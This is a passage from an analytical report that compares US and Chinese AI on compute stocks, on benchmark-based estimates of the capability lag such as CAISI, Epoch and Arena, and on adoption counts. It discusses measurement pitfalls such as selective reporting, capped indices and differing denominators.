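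Peak speed also doesn't count the time that chips often spend waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips. The TOP500 project also runs HPCG, a test that depends heavily on memory and communication, and on it both LineShine and El Capitan reach only about 1% of their Linpack speed. AI work is less demanding than HPCG, but the choice of measure still matters. In November 2026 Epoch published an index of how well chips run finished models, which adds memory and chip-to-chip links to raw speed. Epoch estimates in *AI chips* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute.

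### Why one count puts China first

A white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, gave China about 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity and the United States 31%. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) repeats these shares without explaining which machines they cover, and lists 5,381 data centres in the United States and 449 in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and production data, instead finds that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

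Missing Chinese chips alone can't explain the difference. If the United States has 72 units, China would need about 91 to lead by 39 to 31. Epoch counts 10 in China, so it would need to have missed 81, more than its entire US count. Doubling the credit for chips without 8-bit support would raise China to 20 units at most.

The age of the figures probably matters more. Stanford HAI estimates that the world total has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so three years earlier it was about 1/36 as large. Old or simple chips for recognising faces and recommending videos would have made up a large share of that smaller total. The 39% figure may have been a fair count of a broad category at an early date, but it doesn't show who can train a frontier model now.

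A made-up example shows how much the definition can change the result. Country A has one million advanced AI chips, each of which does 1,000 trillion calculations per second at 16 bits or 2,000 trillion at 8 bits. Country B has 250,000 advanced chips, each of which does 800 trillion at 16 bits and can't use 8-bit numbers. A also has one million simple chips and B has 12 million, each of which does 100 trillion at 16 bits.

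| What the analyst counts | A (exaflop/s) | B (exaflop/s) | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips at 16 bits | 1,100 | 1,400 | 56% |
| Advanced chips at 16 bits | 1,000 | 200 | 17% |
| Advanced chips, at 8 bits where possible | 2,000 | 200 | 9% |
| The same, by user, if firms in B rent 200,000 of A's advanced chips | 1,600 | 600 | 27% |
| The same without renting, if A's chips are busy 60% of the time and B's 30% | 1,200 | 60 | 5% |

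### Chips that China makes, buys, smuggles and rents

Estimates of China's share also vary because analysts disagree about whose chips to count. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure covers the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total compute, which implies a total of about two million, or 10% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. The low and high smuggling estimates give shares of roughly 8% and 15%, so China is far behind even on the high estimate. One piece of evidence for smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia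 in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound, because outsiders can verify only some of them.

China's domestic production is growing from a very low base. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The 1% estimate follows because it expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much compute out of each gigabyte, which multiplies to a ratio of 99 to one.

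Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, shipped about two million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, about as much compute as China's entire stock at the end of 2025. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% as many as the largest AI site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projects in *Huawei Horinger* that it will grow to 141,000 by early 2028. But compute at the largest site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch, and at that pace Horinger would have only about 3% as much as the largest site by then.

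Imports could change this quickly. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips alone would more than double China's stock.

Rented compute is the hardest part to count. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in foreign data centres, and Epoch leaves these rented chips out of its smuggling estimate. The article *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about nine million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are available to rent. Each 10% of that pool that Chinese firms rented would increase the compute available to them by almost half.

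### How busy the chips are

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that public sources rarely show how fully private clusters are used, and it does not present lists of known facilities as national totals.

Many Chinese chips may be idle, since an estimate of demand falls well below estimates of supply. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analyst estimated China's compute from its uses. Recommendation systems such as Douyin's accounted for 30,000 H100-equivalents, and surveillance, military-related and industrial systems for 45,000. Together with uses the analyst couldn't identify, these made up about 32% of the total, which suggests that China was using a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents, far fewer than the two million implied by the supply estimates. However, the analyst called these uses the hardest to pin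 down, so the gap could equally mean that the demand estimate missed a lot.

Chips can also be busy but used inefficiently. Epoch's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Chinese chips are closing the gap on paper, but their software is unstable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that DeepSeek generated most of its models' output on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips delayed its next model. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

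### Whether compute predicts model quality

The argument that it does starts from experiments in which developers trained many models of different sizes. A language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute *C* rises, roughly as

error ∝ *C*^(−α),

provided that the model and its training data grow too. With α = 0.05, close to early estimates, ten times as much compute cuts the error by 11%. Developers have kept finding that such small improvements add up to useful new abilities, and Pilz and colleagues calculate that the compute behind the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

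On this argument, a country with 7.2 times as much compute (72% against 10%) should have better models, but not overwhelmingly better. The advantage in error is about 9%. It can also be expressed as a time lag. If each country puts the same share of its compute into its best model, and the leader's training runs grow 4.1-fold a year, the follower reaches the leader's level of compute after

log 7.2 ÷ log 4.1 ≈ 1.4 years,

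or 17 months. CAISI measured a lag of about eight months in 2026. So compute picks the right leader, but it doubles the size of the lead. Chinese developers may put a larger share of their chips into their best models, rent chips abroad, or get more out of each chip, for example by learning from published American methods.

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the usual counterexample, and many people concluded from it that a lead in chips no longer mattered. The model was competitive with leading American models, and DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train it. Two thousand chips could do that in 58 days, and at $2 per chip-hour it would cost about $5.6 million. China's estimated stock of chips at the end of 2025 could have done as much calculation in under two hours.

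That figure, however, covers only one training run. It leaves out the failed runs and experiments DeepSeek learned from, and the chips it needed for them. Once DeepSeek had published its cheaper methods, American companies could use them with far more compute. A given level of performance gets cheaper every year for everyone. This is why Stanford HAI found a small open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, matching Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. That result shows that a developer can match an existing level of performance with a much smaller model, but it is much weaker evidence of who will reach the next level first. I don't think the DeepSeek case is a reason to drop compute as a predictor, but it is a good reason not to treat a sevenfold lead in chips as a sevenfold lead in models.

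Compute stocks are a much weaker predictor for individual companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the strongest models, get most of their compute from these and other cloud companies. In September 2026, Epoch began publishing estimates of chip use, separate from ownership, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

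Chips also take time to affect models. Colossus reached about 100,000 H100-equivalents by early September 2024, and xAI released Grok 3, the model it trained there, more than five months later, in February 2025. Developers who must first adapt their software to unfamiliar chips need longer, as DeepSeek did. The models of late 2026 therefore mostly reflect chips that developers had by early 2026. If compute matters as much as the scaling argument implies, the Chinese lag should grow in 2027 and 2028, unless imports or rented chips fill the gap.

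### Compute for training and compute for serving users

A developer trains a model once but uses compute every time someone asks it a question. If a service has 100 million users a day and each takes up six seconds of one chip's time, it uses about 167,000 chip-hours a day. In 17 days, it would use as much chip time as DeepSeek needed to train V3. Epoch argues in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the top developers, so a national total is a poor estimate of how much compute a country can use for training.

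Training AI models and serving them to users also require different equipment. A large training run needs many thousands of chips with fast links between them, usually at one site, so the size of a country's largest data centre is a better metric for training than its total number of chips. A company can serve users from many smaller sites, where memory is often the limit because the chips must store the model and each user's conversation. Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory therefore limits both how many chips it can make and how many people those chips can serve.

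The most useful figure for forecasting deployment would be the compute that each country's companies have for serving users, wherever the chips are, multiplied by utilisation. No public estimate covers all of that for China. Revenue is a rough check. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which is close to the roughly 14% ratio of Chinese to American compute. But Chinese companies charge less for their models, so their models may be used far more than their revenue suggests.

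## AI benchmark scores: three measurements of one gap

Compute limits what a country's developers can build. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers, are meant to measure how capable the resulting models are. In 2026 three organisations used benchmark scores to estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones, and only one of the results sounds like a tie.

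| Source | Evidence | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | Votes by users of the Arena website | Best American and best Chinese model | 1,503 to 1,464 points, or 2.7% |
| CAISI, May 2026 | 16 benchmarks in five domains | GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,260 to 800 points, or about eight months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Published scores on many benchmarks | Leading models of both countries over time | Seven months on average |

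### Arena votes

On the Arena, a user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. If two models have scores *A* and *B*, the chance that the first one wins a comparison is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. A 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model in about 56 out of 100 comparisons.

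The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, and it depends on where the scale starts. The Arena predicts users' preferences from only the difference between two scores, so it could subtract 1,000 from every score without changing any prediction. The lead would then be 8.4%, or 1.6% if the Arena added 1,000 instead. In either case, users would still prefer the American model 56 times out of 100.

The Arena scores can also be converted into a time lag. The top American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. If the scale stayed constant, a gap of 39 points is about five months of American progress, which is much closer to the other two measurements than it appears when stated as 2.7%. The gap had also grown since February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind the American leader.

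Votes probably understate differences in ability. When both models answer an easy request correctly, the user has to choose by style or at random. Stanford HAI used a version of the ranking that adjusts for style, which reduces this problem. It also cites Singh and colleagues, who argue that developers could test variants privately and that training on Arena data raises a model's results there.

### CAISI's scale

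CAISI uses tasks with answers that it can check. Its method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams whose questions differ in difficulty. Each model *i* has one capability θᵢ and each task *j* has one difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model therefore solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models and gave equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted capability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

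OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5.

| DeepSeek V4's chance on a task | Its odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.13 | 11% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 50% | 1 | 12.5 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 112.5 | 99% |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a more exact scale, in which 400 points correspond to ten times the odds. Using that scale makes the multiplier about 14 and raises the figures in the last column by at most three percentage points.

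By the same formula, GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that exactly one of the two models solves. By comparison, Arena users preferred the best American model only 56% of the time. The two figures are for different pairs of models, but much of the difference comes from the tasks, because CAISI includes many that only the strongest models can do.

Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so average scores show a smaller gap than 12.5 to one. On three tasks like those in the last three rows of the table, DeepSeek V4 would average 50% and GPT-5.5 would average 83%, an odds ratio of five to one. The actual odds ratio on CAISI's hardest cyber benchmark, where the scores were 71% and 32%, was also about five to one.

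CAISI estimates the time lag by drawing a trend line through each country's record-setting models and comparing the dates. It found DeepSeek V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. This implies that the American frontier rose by about 55 points a month, enough to double a model's odds of solving a given task every two to three months. The 28-point margin of error on each score adds less than a month of uncertainty to the lag, far less than the choice of benchmarks does.

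### Why DeepSeek's tests gave two months

DeepSeek's own report showed V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's scores on a group of benchmarks support the same conclusion.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of SWE-Bench Verified, two science tests and three mathematics tests | 92% | 87% | 88% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
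| PortBench (translating programs into other languages) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber security) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 was level with Opus 4.6 on the benchmark in the first row, but 14 to 17 points behind on the other three. DeepSeek's report included none of those three.

Selective reporting alone can make a trailing model appear to lead, even if every published score is correct. Suppose a model trails its rival by five points on average, with a standard deviation of ten points across benchmarks. If its developer publishes only the half of the results that compare most favorably with the rival's, the model will appear to lead by about three points.

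Leaked questions also shrink the gap between two models' scores. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. Suppose 20% of a benchmark has leaked and both models have memorised those questions. A model that can solve 90% of the rest scores 92%, and one that can solve 50% scores 60%, so the gap falls from 40 points to 32.

Held-out benchmarks, whose questions the testers keep private, protect against this. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used mostly private. GPT-5.5 scored about the same on PortBench (78%) as on the public SWE-Bench Verified (81%), while DeepSeek V4 dropped from 74% to 44%. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini dropped by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%. A more likely explanation than leaked questions is that every developer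 trains hard on tasks like those in SWE-Bench, and that weaker models gain the most from it.

Some benchmarks also contain faulty questions. Stanford HAI reports error rates of up to 42%, but its chart label suggests that this is the share of faulty questions among the 50 that a statistical method flagged as most suspicious. The rate for a whole benchmark could be much lower.

The pattern was already visible in late 2025. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, almost matched GPT-5 on a broad knowledge test (89.3% against 89.8%) and beat it on one mathematics test. But on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, Kimi scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5%.

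### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls on chips for China, so it is not a neutral judge. Its main safeguard against bias is that it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to check that it was running the model correctly. For mathematics questions, it gave the Chinese model GLM-5.2 the developer's instructions, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without them.

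Keeping a benchmark private helps prevent leaks, but it also keeps outsiders from checking it for mistakes. CAISI says it will publish a detailed description of PortBench. CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers but uses American models through their developers' or cloud providers' services, so the private questions leave its control only when it tests American models. Nothing suggests that the American companies trained on them.

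The weighting is a harder problem because each domain counted equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning benchmark among the nine whose scores CAISI published in May. By July, when CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, the list had shrunk to 15 benchmarks and no longer included abstract reasoning. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The apparent fall in the lag from eight months to six may therefore be partly due to the new list. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, slightly below DeepSeek V4.

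In the July tests, CAISI also turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The public can't do that, so the gap between the products people can use may be smaller, especially in cyber security.

A capability score also leaves out price. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

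### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI also uses item response theory, but it adds a second number for each benchmark. The analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that one number gives the capability a model needs to score 50%, and the other, the slope, gives how sharply scores rise with capability. With slope α, the expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−α(θ − δ)).

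A benchmark on which strong and weak models score similarly gets a low slope and has little effect on the ranking. CAISI's formula in effect gives every task the same slope.

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months. Much of that range comes from the timing of releases. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 on Epoch's index in April 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July, about three months later. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December, which put it more than seven months behind o3. The lag grew because Chinese models' scores barely changed between July and December.

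The scores change as Epoch AI adds results. DeepSeek-V3.2's score later rose to 146.5, a change equal to about a month of recent progress at the frontier. The scores also have wide ranges. In Epoch's data from spring 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 (range 148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 (range 155.4 to 165.8). These ranges overlap, so a lag estimated from a single pair of models could easily be wrong by a couple of months.

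### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The company published results for 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old.

The list was unbalanced. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). None tested cyber security or very long documents, and few tested advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

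scaling01 also estimated K3's lag on two indices. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmarks that leans towards agents and short coding tasks, K3 was between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind. On Epoch's index, with a score that scaling01 calculated from early results, K3 fell between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI had released those models 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier, so those are the limits of the lag.

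The two indices also give opposite forecasts. The trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, while on Epoch's index the lines never cross. The Artificial Analysis index is capped at 100 points, which tends to make followers look as if they are catching up. Epoch's index has no cap.

Both lags are backward-looking, measuring how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level can be longer. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a limited launch in April 2026, and scaling01 expected Chinese models to match it on Epoch's scale around March 2027. That is 11 months after the launch, about twice the backward-looking lag.

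Security tests gave a different result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, K3 completed 17 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven. These tests cover only one domain, and K3's overall cyber score is based on a single benchmark.

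The gap in cyber security has still narrowed. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that recent open models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute found GLM-5.2 closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. CAISI independently matched GLM-5.2 with the same model in its cyber tests.

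In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated the overall lag at four months or more, with a best guess of six, and thought K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practice.

| Chinese model | Release in 2026 | Measurement | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | CAISI, overall | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | CAISI, overall | about 6 |
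| GLM-5.2 | June | UK AI Security Institute, cyber only | 4.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Epoch's index, by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The shortest lags come from a developer's own selection and from the index that gives agents and short coding tasks the most weight.

### Shrinking percentages and later models

The financial research firm Bloomberg Intelligence reports the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives the firm's figures as 10% to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, the gap was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Neither article explains how the firm calculates the percentage. If it uses benchmarks with a maximum score, the percentage could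 fall even if China isn't really catching up.

Chinese experts also disagree about the size of the gap. In the China Daily article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimates it at two to three months. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, says Chinese models are broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use, the areas where CAISI found the widest gaps.

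Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. Schock's *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (2026) reports that it scored 55 points on the Artificial Analysis index, three behind Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave it 46 to 47 points, 11 to 12 behind the leaders. Newer American models could have widened the gap but not lowered Kimi's own score, and neither article explains the change. EconoTimes also reports that, on a separate index, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an earlier American model within 93 days.

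The newest forecasts show the lag growing, mainly because of tighter American limits on chips and rented compute. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of three to 12 months in a 2026 report that 虎嗅网 published in Chinese translation.

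Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. If it lost all access to overseas compute, it would expect that interval to reach 12 months or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model is five months behind the frontier at release, a six-month interval lets the lag grow from five months to 11 before the next release, for an average of eight. A 12-month interval lets it grow to 17, for an average of 11. The average lag is three months longer even though each new model is as close to the frontier at release as before.

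Some of the Chinese progress that these scores measure comes from distillation, which here means training a model on the answers of a stronger American one. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the more important question is what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The present lag doesn't show this, because Chinese developers would then also have less to copy.

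### Image and face recognition

AI benchmarks are too recent to check against deployment five to ten years later, but older AI contests can be checked this way. The best known, the ImageNet challenge, ran from 2010 to 2017 and required programs to name the objects in photographs. In 2015 a Microsoft team based in Beijing won the main classification task. A research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security won it in 2016, and the Beijing start-up Momenta won it in 2017 with a partner at Oxford.

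The wins correctly indicated that Chinese firms were strong in computer vision, but they gave those firms little lasting advantage because the winners published their methods and competitors used them within months. By 2017, 29 of the 38 teams had error rates below 5%, and the organisers ended the contest. The nationality of the 2015 win was unclear, since the team worked in China for an American company. Momenta now sells driving software to carmakers, but it is not among the four leading robotaxi operators.

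Face recognition is a closer parallel to the present contest because the American government ran the test. NIST, the standards institute that now houses CAISI, measures how often an algorithm misjudges whether two photographs show the same person. In late 2018, Chinese developers, including Yitu and SenseTime, ranked at the top.

China did become the largest exporter by number of countries supplied. In a 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein found Chinese companies supplying AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American companies in 32. The survey covers more than face recognition, and it came only a year after the test. It also doesn't show that the scores predicted this better than a naive guess, since Chinese police were already buying these systems on a large scale in 2018. The large home market may have produced the good scores by giving developers money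 and training photographs.

The scores were a worse guide to which companies led. The main Chinese suppliers Feldstein identified were Huawei, Hikvision, Dahua and ZTE, which sold cameras, networks and whole city systems. Yitu withdrew its application to list on the Shanghai stock exchange in 2021, and SenseTime lost money for years. In October 2019 the United States put Yitu, SenseTime, Hikvision and Dahua on its export blacklist. Ranking high in an American government test did not give the Chinese developers access to the American government as a customer.

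Differences between the best face-recognition algorithms had also become too small to matter to most buyers. If one algorithm fails to recognise three travellers in 1,000 and another fails on five, an airport can choose the second because it costs less or works with its cameras. Language models have reached that point for simple work such as summarising a document, but not for the hardest tasks. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target in 41 attempts to exploit known software flaws, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. A security team that needs that ability can't replace the American model with a cheaper one that is a few months behind.

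## AI adoption counts: users, tokens and downloads

Ding's case for counting diffusion is strongest for work that cheaper models already do well, but counts of AI use differ even more than benchmark scores do. In September 2026 Microsoft estimated that 33.0% of working-age Americans used AI, ranking the United States 21st in the world, according to IT Home's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Eight days later a Chinese state agency announced that more than half of China's population used generative AI.

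Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which used the company's own method for both countries, put AI adoption in the second half of 2025 at 16.3% in China and 28.3% in the United States. Comparing the two earlier figures would instead suggest that China was far ahead.

### How Microsoft counts users

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method. Windows computers report visits to a list of AI services, and Microsoft scales the result up to the whole population aged 15 to 64:

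user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones.

Microsoft infers AI use on phones from the ratio of mobile to desktop traffic on the whole web. If 30% of Windows users in a country visit an AI service and half of its people have a computer, 15% of the population use AI on a computer. If mobile and desktop traffic are equal, another 15% use AI on a phone, and subtracting the estimated overlap (15% of 15%) gives a total of about 28%. If mobile traffic is twice desktop traffic, the same Windows data give a total of about 41%.

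Microsoft's measure of AI use leaves out people who use their computers for less than 90 minutes a month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that this threshold applies to all computer activity, not time spent on AI, so someone who tried ChatGPT once can count as much as someone who uses it all day. The measure also excludes AI built into other software, such as office programs.

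Small changes in rank mean very little. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the United States rose from 24th to 21st in early 2026 by passing Denmark, Germany and Poland, which it then led by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points.

### Why China's official total is so much higher

China's official figures come from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which has surveyed internet use since 1997. It counted 249 million users of generative AI at the end of 2024, 515 million in June 2025 and 602 million that December. The total for June 2026 was more than 700 million, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). Wang (2026) describes this figure as an estimate in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*.

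Microsoft's 16.3% implies about 160 million Chinese users in late 2025, roughly a quarter of CNNIC's total. Much of the difference probably comes from Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. Misra and colleagues' published list of services includes DeepSeek and the chatbots of Baidu and Alibaba, but not Doubao. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May 2026 and DeepSeek had 130 million, according to the research firm QuestMobile (TechNode, 2026). Microsoft had estimated DeepSeek's share of the Chinese market at 89%, which is hard to believe unless its data missed Doubao.

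The omission could also make growth look like decline. Microsoft's data put China's user share at 20% in mid-2025 but 16.3% for the second half of the year. Some people may have stopped using AI, but anyone who switched from DeepSeek to Doubao would also have dropped out of the count.

CNNIC's total probably overstates AI use. CNNIC defines an internet user as someone who has been online in the past six months, and if it treats AI the same way, a single question in that time makes someone an AI user. QuestMobile found 499 million monthly users of AI apps, about 200 million fewer than CNNIC's total. QuestMobile counts AI built into phones and other apps separately, which may explain part of the gap. Users of AI apps averaged 183 minutes a month, or about six minutes a day. Adding up the users of individual apps would overstate the total, because Doubao, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen alone add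 up to 679 million, more than QuestMobile's figure for all AI apps.

Regular use is growing faster than the official total. QuestMobile's monthly figure rose 85% in a year, while CNNIC's total rose about 36%. Most users still use AI for simple things. According to People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026), 76.0% of users ask it questions, but only 32.5% use it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides.

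American surveys also give much higher figures than Microsoft does. In a survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025. Stanford HAI's 2026 report stated that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, but it also ranked the United States 24th using Microsoft's figure of 28.3%.

### The United States and China side by side

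The table uses figures from 2025, because that is the latest year for which the same or similar counts exist for both countries.

| Measure | United States | China | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 15–64, Microsoft | 28.3% | 16.3% | United States |
| Users implied by that share | about 62 million | about 160 million | China |
| Share of people, national surveys | 54.6% of ages 18–64 | 42.8% of all ages | Unclear |
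| Users implied by the surveys | about 110 million | 602 million | China |
| Tokens per day, mid-2025 | about 32 trillion at Google alone | 30 trillion | United States |
| Share of downloads of new open-weight models | 15.8% | 17.1% | China |

China has more total users by either method because it has about four times as many people. The published percentages can't show which country has the higher adoption rate because they have different denominators. If every Chinese user were between 15 and 64, the Chinese share of that age group would be about 62%, higher than the American share. The true figure is lower because some users are children or pensioners.

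### Tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and AI companies charge business customers by the token. China's National Data Administration estimated that the country processed 30 trillion tokens a day in mid-2025 and 140 trillion in March 2026. Google reported processing 980 trillion a month in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day. Google alone was therefore processing about as many tokens as all of China in mid-2025, though its total included the AI summaries it automatically shows above search results.

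Token counts favour long automated jobs over people. An AI agent usually rereads everything it has done so far before each new step. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, an agent that takes 50 steps processes

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens.

A short chat might use 1,000 tokens, so an agent job that uses 2.55 million counts as much as 2,550 chats. If the agent fails and starts again, the job counts twice. A better agent that needs only 25 steps uses about a quarter as many tokens, so progress in AI can lower the token count.

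Some of the most quoted token rankings come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that models from the phone maker Xiaomi reached nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's volume within a year. The delivery company Meituan released a model in June 2026 that reached the top three by the end of the month. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reports CNNIC's finding that the top six models on a global usage ranking were all Chinese.

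OpenRouter is a poor sample of the world's AI use. In late 2025 it handled about one trillion tokens a day, a small fraction of Google's volume. Large companies mostly buy American models directly from their developers or from cloud providers, so OpenRouter doesn't count that use. Its customers are mainly developers who compare prices, and new models are often free there for a few weeks. OpenRouter's ranking is good evidence that Chinese models are popular with cost-conscious developers, but not that most of the world's AI work runs on them.

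### Downloads

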